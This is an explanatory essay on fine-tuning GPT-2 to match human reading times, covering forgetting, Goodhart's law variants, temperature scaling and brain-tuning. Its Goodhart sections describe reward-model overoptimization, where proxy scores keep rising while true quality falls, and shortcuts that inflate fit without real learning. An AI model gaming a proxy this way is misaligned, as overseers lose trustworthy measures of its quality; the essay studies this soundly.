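Readers of garden-path sentences go back to reread more than surprisal can explain, apparently to correct mistakes. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap separately for times when readers moved forward from a difficult word and times when they went back. Like Yoshida and colleagues, they fitted regressions to ordinary sentences and applied them to garden paths. The table compares readers with the models that came closest to them at the word that resolves the ambiguity, averaged over three kinds of garden path.

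| Effect of the ambiguity | Readers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Extra time on the word before going back | 51 ms | 6 ms |
| Increase in how often readers go back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time until readers move past the word, if they go back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal accounts for most of the delay when readers carry on, but for only about a tenth of it when they go back.

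Timkey and colleagues also checked whether a curved relationship between surprisal and difficulty could explain the gap. When readers went back to earlier text from an ordinary word with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, they took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the word. They took an average of 1,840 milliseconds for garden-path words with the same surprisal. No curve can fit both averages, because a curve gives only one time for each surprisal.

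To explain even a low estimate of the rereading delay one word later, a word would have to be about 17 billion times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the unambiguous one, a surprisal difference of about 34 bits. Under the model with the steepest slope, the highest surprisal of any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits.

Neither alignment experiment trained a model directly on rereading times. But ordinary gaze duration combines the first two rows of the table, so it includes some of the delay that surprisal fails to explain. The self-paced reading times that Yoshida and colleagues used also include some of it. Garden paths are rare in newspapers and stories, so this delay should matter less in Kiegeland and colleagues' experiment.

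All these studies show that reading times depend on more than prediction. None of them trained a language model on reading times, so they do not show that the other influences end up in a trained model's probabilities.

### Changes in the regression during training

Kiegeland and colleagues observed that the regression coefficients shifted, up for surprisal and down for length, which hints that this does happen. The pattern was most consistent when the training and test sentences came from the same collection, which is also where the fit improved most. When they came from different collections, the pattern was often unclear. In runs with a strong KL penalty, the coefficient for surprisal rose more steadily, and the coefficient for unigram surprisal fell.

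Surprisal could come to account for part of the effect of word length on reading time. Suppose that each bit of surprisal adds 3 milliseconds, and training raises a word's surprisal by half a bit for every letter. Surprisal then accounts for an extra 1.5 milliseconds per letter, and the coefficient for length falls by the same amount. The model now gives long words lower probabilities than before, for reasons unrelated to the text.

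Such a transfer does not improve the fit by itself, but it might happen as a by-product if surprisal captures something that the linear length term misses, such as the extra time readers take to look again at a very long word. The fit would then improve, even on new sentences, without the model's expectations becoming more like those of human readers.

Kiegeland and colleagues take the rising coefficient as a sign that surprisal had become a better predictor of reading times. But they did not standardise the predictors, so the coefficient would also rise if the surprisals became less spread out. Flatter predictions would narrow the spread, because they make likely words more surprising and unlikely words less so. Earlier work had found that flattening a model's probabilities improves its fit to reading times.

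The rise in the coefficient is evidence against the idea that perplexity went up mainly because training stretched the surprisals, as in the doubling example. In that case, the coefficient would have fallen. One could estimate how much of the change comes from word length and frequency by comparing each word's surprisal before and after training and testing whether the difference depends on its length or frequency. Kiegeland and colleagues do not report such a test.

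### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose earlier abilities when they learn a new task, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on reading times raises this risk because the training sets are small and the objective does not reward text prediction. GPT-2 small has roughly 100,000 parameters for every word of the Provo training set, so many parameter settings would fit the reading times equally well. The objective does not favour the settings that preserve the model's other predictions.

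Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model will forget. They first took a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even number, so many different solutions had perfect accuracy. They then measured how much worse the network had become at recognising clothes.

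The KL divergence from the original network's outputs to the new one's, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. The table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that each quantity explained with a quadratic fit.

| Predictor | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to trained | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
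| Change in the weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

The researchers also worked out which set of correct answers was closest to the original network's outputs. Training on those answers caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because they changed the distance from the original outputs on purpose and forgetting changed with it.

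In language models with 3 billion parameters, the same KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. Kiegeland and colleagues use KL divergence in the same direction in their penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forgot little when they trained on answers they generated themselves, and more when the answers came from elsewhere, even if they reached the same accuracy on the new task. It made little difference whether the training also lowered the probability of wrong answers. Reading-time training uses fixed texts by human authors, so by this account it should cause more forgetting. It also raises the probability of some words in those texts and lowers that of others. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided a simple method of that kind because it was unstable. The reading-time reward partly protects against instability because the error grows again if a surprisal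 moves too far.

Later work supports the link between KL divergence and forgetting but finds it weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which is an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems and found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew. Larger models lost less, but GPT-2 large lost the most in the garden-path experiment, possibly because of a few unstable runs.

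*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning damages the groups of attention heads that support an ability, which the divergence does not capture. Training on fixed answers taught the model a new task faster, but it damaged more of these groups, and the model forgot more.

Another limitation is that the divergence can differ between kinds of text. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss on an old task has an upper bound that depends on the KL divergence on that task's own data. Staying close to the original model on the new data is enough only if the two kinds of data are similar. For text prediction, the identity at the start of this section gives an exact relationship. If a text followed the original model's probabilities, the rise in average surprisal on it would equal the KL divergence on that text. A small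 divergence on newspaper sentences therefore does not rule out a large loss on other text, such as computer code.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports uneven results from adding a KL penalty. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score for following instructions fell from 85 to 68 percent after training on invented news articles, and to 65 percent when the penalty was added. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 37 to 24 percent after training on the same articles, but only to 36 percent with the penalty.

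Unlike GPT-2, these newer models had been trained further to follow instructions and solve problems, and the skills that suffered most were largely the ones this training had improved. The reading experiments damaged GPT-2's basic ability to predict text, so the size of the effect in the newer models is a poor guide to its size in GPT-2.

Training on relative clauses raised perplexity for little gain in human likeness, as one would expect from forgetting. When Kiegeland and colleagues increased the weight of the KL penalty, the model diverged less from the original GPT-2 and its perplexity rose less. This shows that how far training moves a model from the original affects how much its predictions worsen. It doesn't separate forgetting from the effect of matching readers, because the penalty also reduced the gain in reading-time fit.

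## Is the loss a case of Goodhart's law?

The answer depends on why someone trained the model on reading times. If a psychologist wants to model readers, worse text prediction does not show that reading-time fit has failed as a measure, and some loss of prediction accuracy may be necessary. Reading-time fit was the wrong target for a developer who wants a better model of language, although it had stopped being a good sign of quality before anyone trained on it. Goodhart's law can still affect the psychologist's work, because training can improve the fit in ways unrelated to what readers expect. Researchers have found one such shortcut and suspect that another improvement in fit has a similar flaw.

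### Two goals

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the idea to any system that people optimise with a metric. It defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a proxy and the optimiser's intended goal. By this definition, the proxy must have tracked the goal beforehand, and optimising the proxy must have broken that link.

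Kiegeland and colleagues aim to model how human readers predict words. They reason that if a model predicts reading times better, its probabilities will be closer to the reader's. A rise in perplexity does not by itself mean that they failed at this goal.

Garden-path training raised the perplexity of GPT-2 small on Natural Stories from 53 to 80. This rise is not evidence for or against success, because nobody knows what perplexity readers' own probabilities would give that text. If it would be 80, the trained model has the same perplexity as a perfect model of the readers. If it would be 60, the trained model has overshot, and part of the rise is just damage to its predictions.

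For a developer who wants better text prediction, the loss looks like a typical case of Goodhart's law. In early studies of small models, lower perplexity went with a better fit to reading times, so the fit looked like a sign of a good language model and the developer had some reason to optimise it. But optimising the fit worsened perplexity, which directly measures text prediction.

The loss is hard to call a case of Goodhart's law because the relationship between reading-time fit and text prediction had reversed before any training on reading times. Among the three sizes of GPT-2 in the alignment experiments, the better text predictors already fit reading times worse, so training did not destroy a useful proxy. The developer's mistake was to rely on a correlation from weaker models. That is still a proxy error, and a broad use of "Goodhart's law" covers it.

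It is fairer to judge the published experiments by the psychologist's goal, because both research groups set out to model readers. The remaining question is whether a better fit to reading times still means a better model of the reader once the language model has been trained on those times.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each can arise with reading times.

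The regressional variant comes from noise, because selecting the highest score on an imperfect measure also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest candidates will on average be less exceptional in ability than in height. Similarly, when researchers measure a model's fit to reading times at about 100 points during training and report the best result, as Kiegeland and colleagues did, some of the reported gain is luck.

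In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Suppose a model learns to give long words a higher surprisal only because they are long. Its fit to reading times could improve, since the higher surprisal would capture some of the extra time the eyes need to move across long words, even though readers find the words no less predictable than before.

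The extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when optimisation creates conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. Researchers found the roughly linear relationship between surprisal and reading time mainly in ordinary text. In garden-path sentences, part of the delay is time readers spend correcting a mistake. A model that has to explain the whole delay through surprisal may need probabilities far lower than any reader's.

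The adversarial variant requires an agent with a different goal. If researchers ranked language models by reading-time fit, a developer who cared only about the ranking could train on the published test data. GPT-2 is not an adversary in this sense, since nothing suggests it has a strategy for deceiving the people who train it.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the variants tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation increases. Solving the first therefore doesn't guarantee that the others are solved. For example, the random control that Kiegeland and colleagues ran gives a rough idea of the regressional effect, but it can't show whether the model learned about word length or about expectation from real reading times.

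*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection matters here because ordinary noise reduces the gain from optimisation without turning it into a loss. Suppose that the true quality of candidate models has a variance of 4 and the measurement noise a variance of 1, both normally distributed. A model that scores 10 points above average is then on average 4/(4 + 1) × 10 = 8 points better. The measure exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still indicates a better model. Optimisation does harm only if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, or if one of the other variants applies.

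### Measure = goal + error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when selection on an imperfect measure helps and when it harms. Their model is

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. They assume at first that the error is independent of the goal. Optimisation means keeping only the options with the highest values of *M*, and it becomes stronger as the share they keep gets smaller.

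The outcome depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly the probability falls as values become more extreme. A normal distribution has a very thin tail, and an exponential distribution has a thicker one. A power law has the thickest, with huge values being rare but not negligible.

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, but its correlation with the measure among the selected options slowly falls to zero |
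| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation among the selected options becomes negative |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a weak Goodhart's law if further optimisation is useless and a strong one if it is harmful.

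The harm in the third row arises because, when errors follow a power law, those that exceed a higher minimum tend to exceed it by more. Suppose an option needs a measured score of at least 10 to be selected, and the probability density of errors is proportional to their size to the power −3.5. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and its score averages 16 when it does. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its score then averages 16.7. Among the options that pass, those with lower goal values therefore tend to score higher.

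A high initial correlation offers little protection in such cases. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49 percent may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Much stricter selection is safe when the errors are normally distributed.

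They also constructed a case in which the goal gets worse without limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst, so the highest scores come mostly from terrible options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence more generally. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the measure, whatever the correlation between goal and error. They call this benign because optimising the measure still works, although it becomes less informative among the top options. How fast the goal rises depends on the covariance of goal and error. If the goal has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, each additional point on the measure comes with 0.8 points of the goal when the two are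 independent, 0.71 points when their covariance is 1, and 1 point when it is −1.

In their second case, the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large where the goal is small. Strict selection then drives the goal towards its minimum of zero and, unexpectedly, does so faster when the error has a thinner tail. With a threshold of 10 and a minimum error of 1, the average goal value is roughly 0.01 if the error's density falls with the third power of its size and 0.001 if it falls with the fourth. The harm therefore depends on the link between error and goal as well as on the thickness of the tail.

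Applying these results to reading times would mean treating each possible set of GPT-2's weights as an option, reading-time fit as the measure, and closeness to the human predictor as the goal. Nobody has estimated how the error is distributed over such models. The error is unlikely to be independent of the goal, because a model can improve its fit by including the effects of word length or eye movements in its surprisal values, which moves it away from the reader's expectations. The theorems also describe selection for ever higher scores, whereas noise in the reading times limits how well any model can fit new sentences. The theorems therefore show which outcomes are possible, but do not predict which one will occur for GPT-2.

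*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the same mathematics to argue that developers cannot find the breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal. The paper is about general-purpose AI systems, and it recommends limiting their optimisation. For reading times, the argument implies that researchers can't calculate a safe number of training steps, so they would have to measure the goal during training.

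### The curve when the goal is known

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed an experiment in which they could measure the goal. They studied preference training with a separate reward model, a network that learns to score answers as people would. Collecting enough human judgments to track the true quality of the answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of these labels. The researchers then optimised answers for a small model's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

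One of their two methods was best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary answers has a simple formula:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. The score rises at first, reaches a maximum of *α*²/4*β* at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and then falls. The table shows the curve for *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

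| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from about 147 answers gives the best result. With more answers, the chosen answer's proxy score keeps rising, but its quality falls.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller *β*, so gold scores fell less steeply. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model's weights to raise the proxy score. Gold scores again rose and then fell, but followed a slightly different formula, *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*). Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, because optimised answers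 differ more and more from those the proxy learned to score.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, later looked for the same pattern outside language, in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. They created proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in various proportions, and increased the optimisation step by step. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, so a fall is common but far from inevitable. The percentage depends on how they created the proxies, and it is not the risk for any particular real-world proxy.

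Karwowski and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. The possible behaviours in such an environment form a shape with flat sides and corners, and optimisation moves along its surface towards the corner with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy and the true reward point in similar enough directions, they lead to the same corner. If the angle between them exceeds a critical value, the path turns towards a different corner and the true reward starts to fall. On this account, a slightly wrong proxy may be harmless, but making it somewhat worse can cause it to fail abruptly.

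The comparison with reading times is limited by a gap that Gao and colleagues say they did not study, between the labels people give and what people really want. Their proxy fails because it learned the gold model's judgments imperfectly. The reading experiments have no learned reward model, and a regression compares surprisals with real reading times. The doubtful step there is inferring the reader's expectations from the reading times, which corresponds to the gap that Gao and colleagues left out.

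### A rise and fall in reading data?

The clearest rise and fall in reading research is inverse scaling, in which a model's fit to human reading times improves and then worsens as the model gets better at predicting text. Psychologists had taken good text prediction as a sign that a model was close to the reader. If reading-time fit is a reasonable measure of that closeness, inverse scaling is a textbook case of Goodhart's law, with perplexity as the proxy. Kiegeland and colleagues reversed the roles, optimising reading-time fit to undo the decline.

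In their own runs, the fit to new sentences typically peaked near the end of training, so it fell little or not at all. That is good evidence against overfitting, which Gao and colleagues and El-Mhamdi and Hoang both describe as a form of Goodhart's law in which the score on the training data is the proxy. It does not show whether the models became more like human readers, because the test on new sentences still measures only reading-time fit. This is like tracking only the proxy score in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where that score kept rising.

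Perplexity gives a second curve, which tracks the developer's goal of predicting text well. Kiegeland and colleagues report that perplexity rose at every strength of the KL penalty, and they mention no early stage at which text prediction improved. If the proxy had been useful at first and failed only under optimization, training would normally have improved text prediction before making it worse. They report no such improvement, as we would expect if the relationship between fit to reading times and text prediction had already reversed before training started.

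The relative-clause training by Yoshida and colleagues comes closer to a failure of the psychologist's goal. The models moved slightly towards the slowdown they were trained to reproduce, but their fit to ordinary reading times mostly got worse. If surprisal is the wrong explanation for that slowdown, training a model's probabilities to reproduce it should make the model less like a human reader elsewhere, and this is apparently what happened. However, the researchers compared the models only before and after training, using a regression without spillover, so their results can't show whether the fit improved before it got worse.

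### The shortcut through the slope

The best-documented Goodhart effect in this work is the shortcut from Yoshida and colleagues' preliminary experiments. Lower surprisal on ordinary words steepened the regression's slope, which raised the estimates at the critical words of garden-path sentences.

An invented example shows how much this can achieve. Suppose an easy ordinary word has a surprisal of 2 bits and people read it in 300 milliseconds, while a harder one has a surprisal of 6 bits and takes 320 milliseconds. The slope is then 5 milliseconds per bit and the constant is 290 milliseconds. The critical word has a surprisal of 4 bits and takes 310 milliseconds in the unambiguous sentence, but has a surprisal of 10 bits and takes 440 milliseconds in the garden-path version. Now suppose training lowers the surprisal of the harder ordinary word from 6 bits to 3 and changes nothing else.

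| | Before | After | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (ms per bit) | 5 | 20 | – |
| Constant (ms) | 290 | 260 | – |
| Critical word, unambiguous (ms) | 310 | 340 | 310 |
| Critical word, garden path (ms) | 340 | 460 | 440 |
| Garden-path effect (ms) | 30 | 120 | 130 |

The model now appears to explain 92 percent of the garden-path effect instead of 23 percent. Its surprisals at the critical word have not changed, so it has learned nothing about garden paths. All of the improvement comes from the ordinary word, which people still read in 320 milliseconds. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. A larger estimated delay would normally indicate that the model assigns the critical word a higher surprisal, but training increased the estimate without changing that surprisal.

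New test sentences would not necessarily have exposed the shortcut. Yoshida and colleagues' final test also takes its coefficients from ordinary sentences, so a model that had learned to compress surprisals on words in such sentences generally would have a steeper slope there too. In the example, the researchers' added penalty would apply to the change in the slope from 5 to 20 and in the constant from 290 to 260.

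With the penalty, most of the improvement has to come through the surprisals of the critical words, as it should under the theory. But the penalty blocks only the route that had already been found. It doesn't distinguish a higher surprisal that reflects a reader's expectation from one that reflects the time a reader spends correcting a mistake.

### Temperature scaling and the "right reasons"

Training is not the only way to improve the fit. In *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg left GPT-2's weights alone and flattened its probabilities with a single number, the temperature *T*:

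new probability of *w* = *p*(*w*)^(1/*T*) / sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all possible next words

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more equal. For example, suppose one word has a probability of 0.8 and four others have 0.05 each. At a temperature of 2.5, the first falls to 0.43 and the others rise to 0.14 each. The likely word's surprisal rises from 0.32 to 1.21 bits, and each unlikely word's falls from 4.32 to 2.81 bits.

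Flattening the predictions improved the fit for all four sizes of GPT-2 on all three datasets, by 23 to 43 percent on Dundee, 60 to 89 percent on Natural Stories and 14 to 24 percent on Brown. The best temperature was between 2.5 and 3.25. The fit, which is the proxy here, declined once the temperature passed its best value. This differs from the curve that Gao and colleagues found, in which the proxy kept rising while the goal fell.

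Text prediction became much worse. For GPT-2 small on Dundee, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.4 to 28.7 percentage points. The KL divergence from the original probabilities to the best-fitting ones was between 3.1 and 4.3. Even if the unit is bits, the smaller of the two usual units, a divergence of 3.1 would multiply perplexity by more than eight on text that followed GPT-2's original probabilities. Garden-path training multiplied the small model's perplexity on Natural Stories by only 1.5.

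Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg use this divergence to estimate how far each model is from the human predictor. Because nobody can observe human probabilities directly, they have to assume that the temperature that best fits reading times also gives the probabilities closest to human ones. If the fit improves for some other reason, the estimate is wrong.

They found that most of the benefit came from words that GPT-2 splits into several pieces. This is a reason to worry, because flattening applies to each piece separately, so its effect on a word depends partly on how GPT-2's vocabulary splits the word, which has nothing to do with the reader. For example, a word with a probability of 0.64 has 0.64 bits of surprisal. If the word is a single piece with four equally likely alternatives, flattening at a temperature of 2.5 raises its surprisal to 1.50 bits. If GPT-2 instead splits it into two pieces,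 each with a probability of 0.8 and four equally likely alternatives, the same flattening raises its surprisal from 0.64 bits to 2.43.

GPT-2 tends to split rare and long words, which people also read slowly. Flattening may therefore improve the fit just by adding surprisal to split words. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg consider this artefact likely, and ask in their paper's title whether the fit improves for the "right reasons". They also mention two alternatives. Readers may find rare words less predictable than GPT-2 does, in which case flattening corrects a real difference. Or readers may look more than once at the words that GPT-2 splits, so that their reading times overstate how surprising the words were. To test for the artefact, they suggest retraining GPT-2 with a vocabulary that contains every word in the reading data as a single piece, and checking whether flattening still helps.

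Fine-tuning on reading times could exploit the same pattern, because it also adds up the surprisals of a word's pieces. If people read split words more slowly than the regression predicts, training will raise the surprisal of every piece. Comparing the trained models' gains on split and unsplit words would show how much of the improvement comes from this pattern.

### Does transfer answer the doubt?

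The trained models' gains carried over to other collections and other readers and, after garden-path training, to other constructions and ordinary prose. This is the main evidence that the models learned something real. It rules out memorisation and makes it unlikely that shortcuts specific to one dataset or one kind of sentence fully explain the gains.

Gains on new data show that the models learned something general about reading times, but this could be readers' expectations, some other regular influence on reading, or a mixture of the two. With temperature scaling, for example, a similar temperature improved the fit on three datasets that differ in texts, readers and method, yet the cause may be the way GPT-2 splits words. An artefact carries over to new data as long as its cause is present there too. Long words tend to take more time to read in any collection, readers skip words in every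 eye-tracking dataset, and GPT-2 uses the same vocabulary throughout.

### The missing measure

Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimisation because they had a gold score that did not depend on the proxy. The equivalent for reading would be an estimate of the probabilities in a reader's mind, which would have to cover improbable words and come from something other than reading times. Researchers could compare this estimate with a model's probabilities at regular points during training to see whether the two converge throughout or begin to separate while the fit to reading times is still improving.

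Asking people to guess the next word can measure how predictable they find it, but only for likely words. Yoshida and colleagues point out that, under surprisal theory, the difference between probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0099 has the same effect on reading time as the difference between 0.01 and 0.99, because both are ratios of 99, or about 6.6 bits. A hundred guessers can easily distinguish 0.01 from 0.99. But they would produce a word with probability 0.0099 only about once on average, and would probably not produce one with probability 0.0001 at all. It would take 10,000 guessers to expect a single guess of that word.

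Yoshida and colleagues suggest two ways to make up for the lack of direct evidence. One is to restrict which models count as models of the reader, for example by allowing only as much training text as a person encounters, or by ruling out training on reading times. This would rely on an argument about plausibility instead of a measurement, and ruling out training on reading times would exclude their own models. The other is to require that the brain really represents the competing analyses of a sentence and their probabilities, as Hale and Levy seem to have assumed. Brain recordings could then in principle contradict a model that fits reading times for the wrong reasons.

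There may also be more than one set of human predictions to measure. Kiegeland and colleagues expect these to change with the task, for instance between skimming a text and proofreading it. A model aligned to one kind of reading could then be wrong about another even if the proxy had not failed, so an independent measure would have to come from people who read in the same way as those whose reading times trained the model.

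## Does training on other human measures also cost general ability?

Training on other human measures has usually not reduced general ability in the experiments published so far. Researchers have trained models on brain recordings, estimated eye movements, people's guesses at the next word and choices in psychology experiments, and most of the abilities they tested afterwards stayed the same or improved. The main exception is training on instructions and preferences, which often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text even as it gets better at answering questions. These results are hard to compare with those for reading times, though, because few of the other experiments measured perplexity on ordinary text.

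### Brain recordings in speech models

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The scanner takes an image of the brain about every two seconds and divides it into thousands of small cubes called voxels. In brain-tuning, researchers fine-tune a model so that its internal states as it processes a story predict the voxel activity of a person who hears or reads the same story.

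Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*, trained three speech models to predict brain recordings. The models were Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's audio encoder, each with about 90 million parameters. The recordings came from eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories in a scanner. An added layer predicted voxel activity from the model's averaged output, and training adjusted both this layer and the model's own weights to reduce the squared error. A separate model was tuned on each listener's data.

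The tuned models did better than the originals on five of six tasks, including speech recognition and identifying the speech sounds in a recording. On the sixth task, recognising emotions, one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

The controls suggest that the brain data caused the gains. Training on brain recordings shuffled so that they no longer matched the audio did not help, and neither did further training on the audio alone. Training on the internal states of a larger speech model generally helped less than brain-tuning. But Whisper's improvement is easy to overrate, because its encoder often did little better than chance before tuning.

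In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained a single model on about 16 hours of brain recordings from each of three people. The model's predictions of brain activity improved by up to 50 percent, and they also improved for people whose recordings it had not been trained on. At every amount of training data tested, the tuned models did at least as well as the originals on other tasks, which Moussa and Toneva take to rule out catastrophic forgetting.

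That conclusion is too strong, because the new study tested only identifying speech sounds and classifying sentences by phonetic type. In the 2024 study, these were the two tasks that benefited most from training on the internal states of text models, so a loss would be more likely to show up on other tasks. The new study also trained speech models on the internal states of Llama 2, a text model, and brain-tuning with the most data only matched those models' results. The gains may therefore come from information about meaning, whether or not a human brain supplies it.

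We can learn little about perplexity from these results, because wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT learn to fill in hidden stretches of audio and do not assign probabilities to the next word of a text.

### Brain recordings in text models

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) used three text models: GPT-2 small, which was also used in the reading-time experiments; BERT, an older model that fills in missing words; and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from the Moth Radio Hour.

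They trained three versions of each model:

- The brain-tuned version learned to predict the recordings better.
- The brain-misaligned version learned to predict them worse. Its training reversed the gradient from the brain-predicting layer, which removes information about brain activity from the internal states.
- The brain-preserving version went through the same reversed training, but with the brain images in shuffled order, so there was no real link to the text for the training to remove.

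All three versions also continued to train on ordinary text prediction, through the objective

loss = 0.1 × text-prediction loss + 10 × brain loss

The two weights differ so much partly because the losses are on different scales.

Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 datasets from a benchmark called Holmes. For each dataset, a small classifier learns to answer a question about language from a model's internal states, such as whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical. Models are compared in pairs on each dataset, and a model's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which it does significantly better. Win rates do not measure how large the differences are.

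The brain-tuned models had significantly higher win rates than the brain-preserving ones in all six combinations of model and recordings. But the brain-preserving models had themselves gone through adversarial training, which may have harmed them. The comparison with the original models is a better test of whether brain-tuning has a cost:

| Model | *Harry Potter* recordings | Moth Radio Hour recordings |
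|---|---|---|
| BERT | No significant difference | Tuned model better (p < 0.05) |
| GPT-2 small | No significant difference | Tuned model better (p < 0.001) |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Tuned model better (p < 0.001) | Tuned model better (p < 0.01) |

Merlin and Toneva acknowledge that the original models remained stronger in some settings. Both cases without a significant gain used the *Harry Potter* recordings, which have 1,211 images per person, compared with 4,028 for the Moth Radio Hour.

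The brain-misaligned models generally did worse than the brain-preserving ones. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with one set of recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the other. Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs brain alignment to keep its linguistic abilities. A more modest reading is that activity in the brain's language areas depends on grammar and meaning, so training that removes information about that activity also removes some information about language.

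The misaligned and preserving versions predicted text about equally well. Both had been fine-tuned, so this doesn't show whether either predicted text as well as the original model.

### Why a separate output helps

Brain-tuning adds a separate output that predicts brain activity. Suppose a model's internal state is just two numbers, 3 and 1. The next-word score depends only on the first number, and the brain activity prediction depends only on the second. Training can then change the second number from 1 to 2 to match a recording without changing the next-word score.

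Reading-time training has no such second number, so the same word probability has to both predict the text and account for the reading time. If the two require different values, improving the fit to one worsens the fit to the other.

GPT-2 small uses all 768 numbers in its internal state to calculate the probabilities of 50,257 word pieces, so almost any change to the state shifts some predictions. Brain-tuning could therefore harm text prediction, which is a good reason to keep a text-prediction term in the objective.

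### Gaze as an extra input

Human data can also be given to a model as input. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added gaze features to reward models, the networks that score answers in preference training. The features include how long and how often a reader would look at each word. Two neural networks trained on eye-tracking collections such as Dundee, Provo and ZuCo predicted these features, so no one's eyes were tracked as they read the answers.

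The reward models had to pick the answer people preferred from each pair. The table shows their accuracy in percent, including the best result from the combinations of features and methods the researchers tried.

| Base model | OpenAssistant, without gaze | With gaze | HelpSteer2, without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 | 53.3 | 62.4 |
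| Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |

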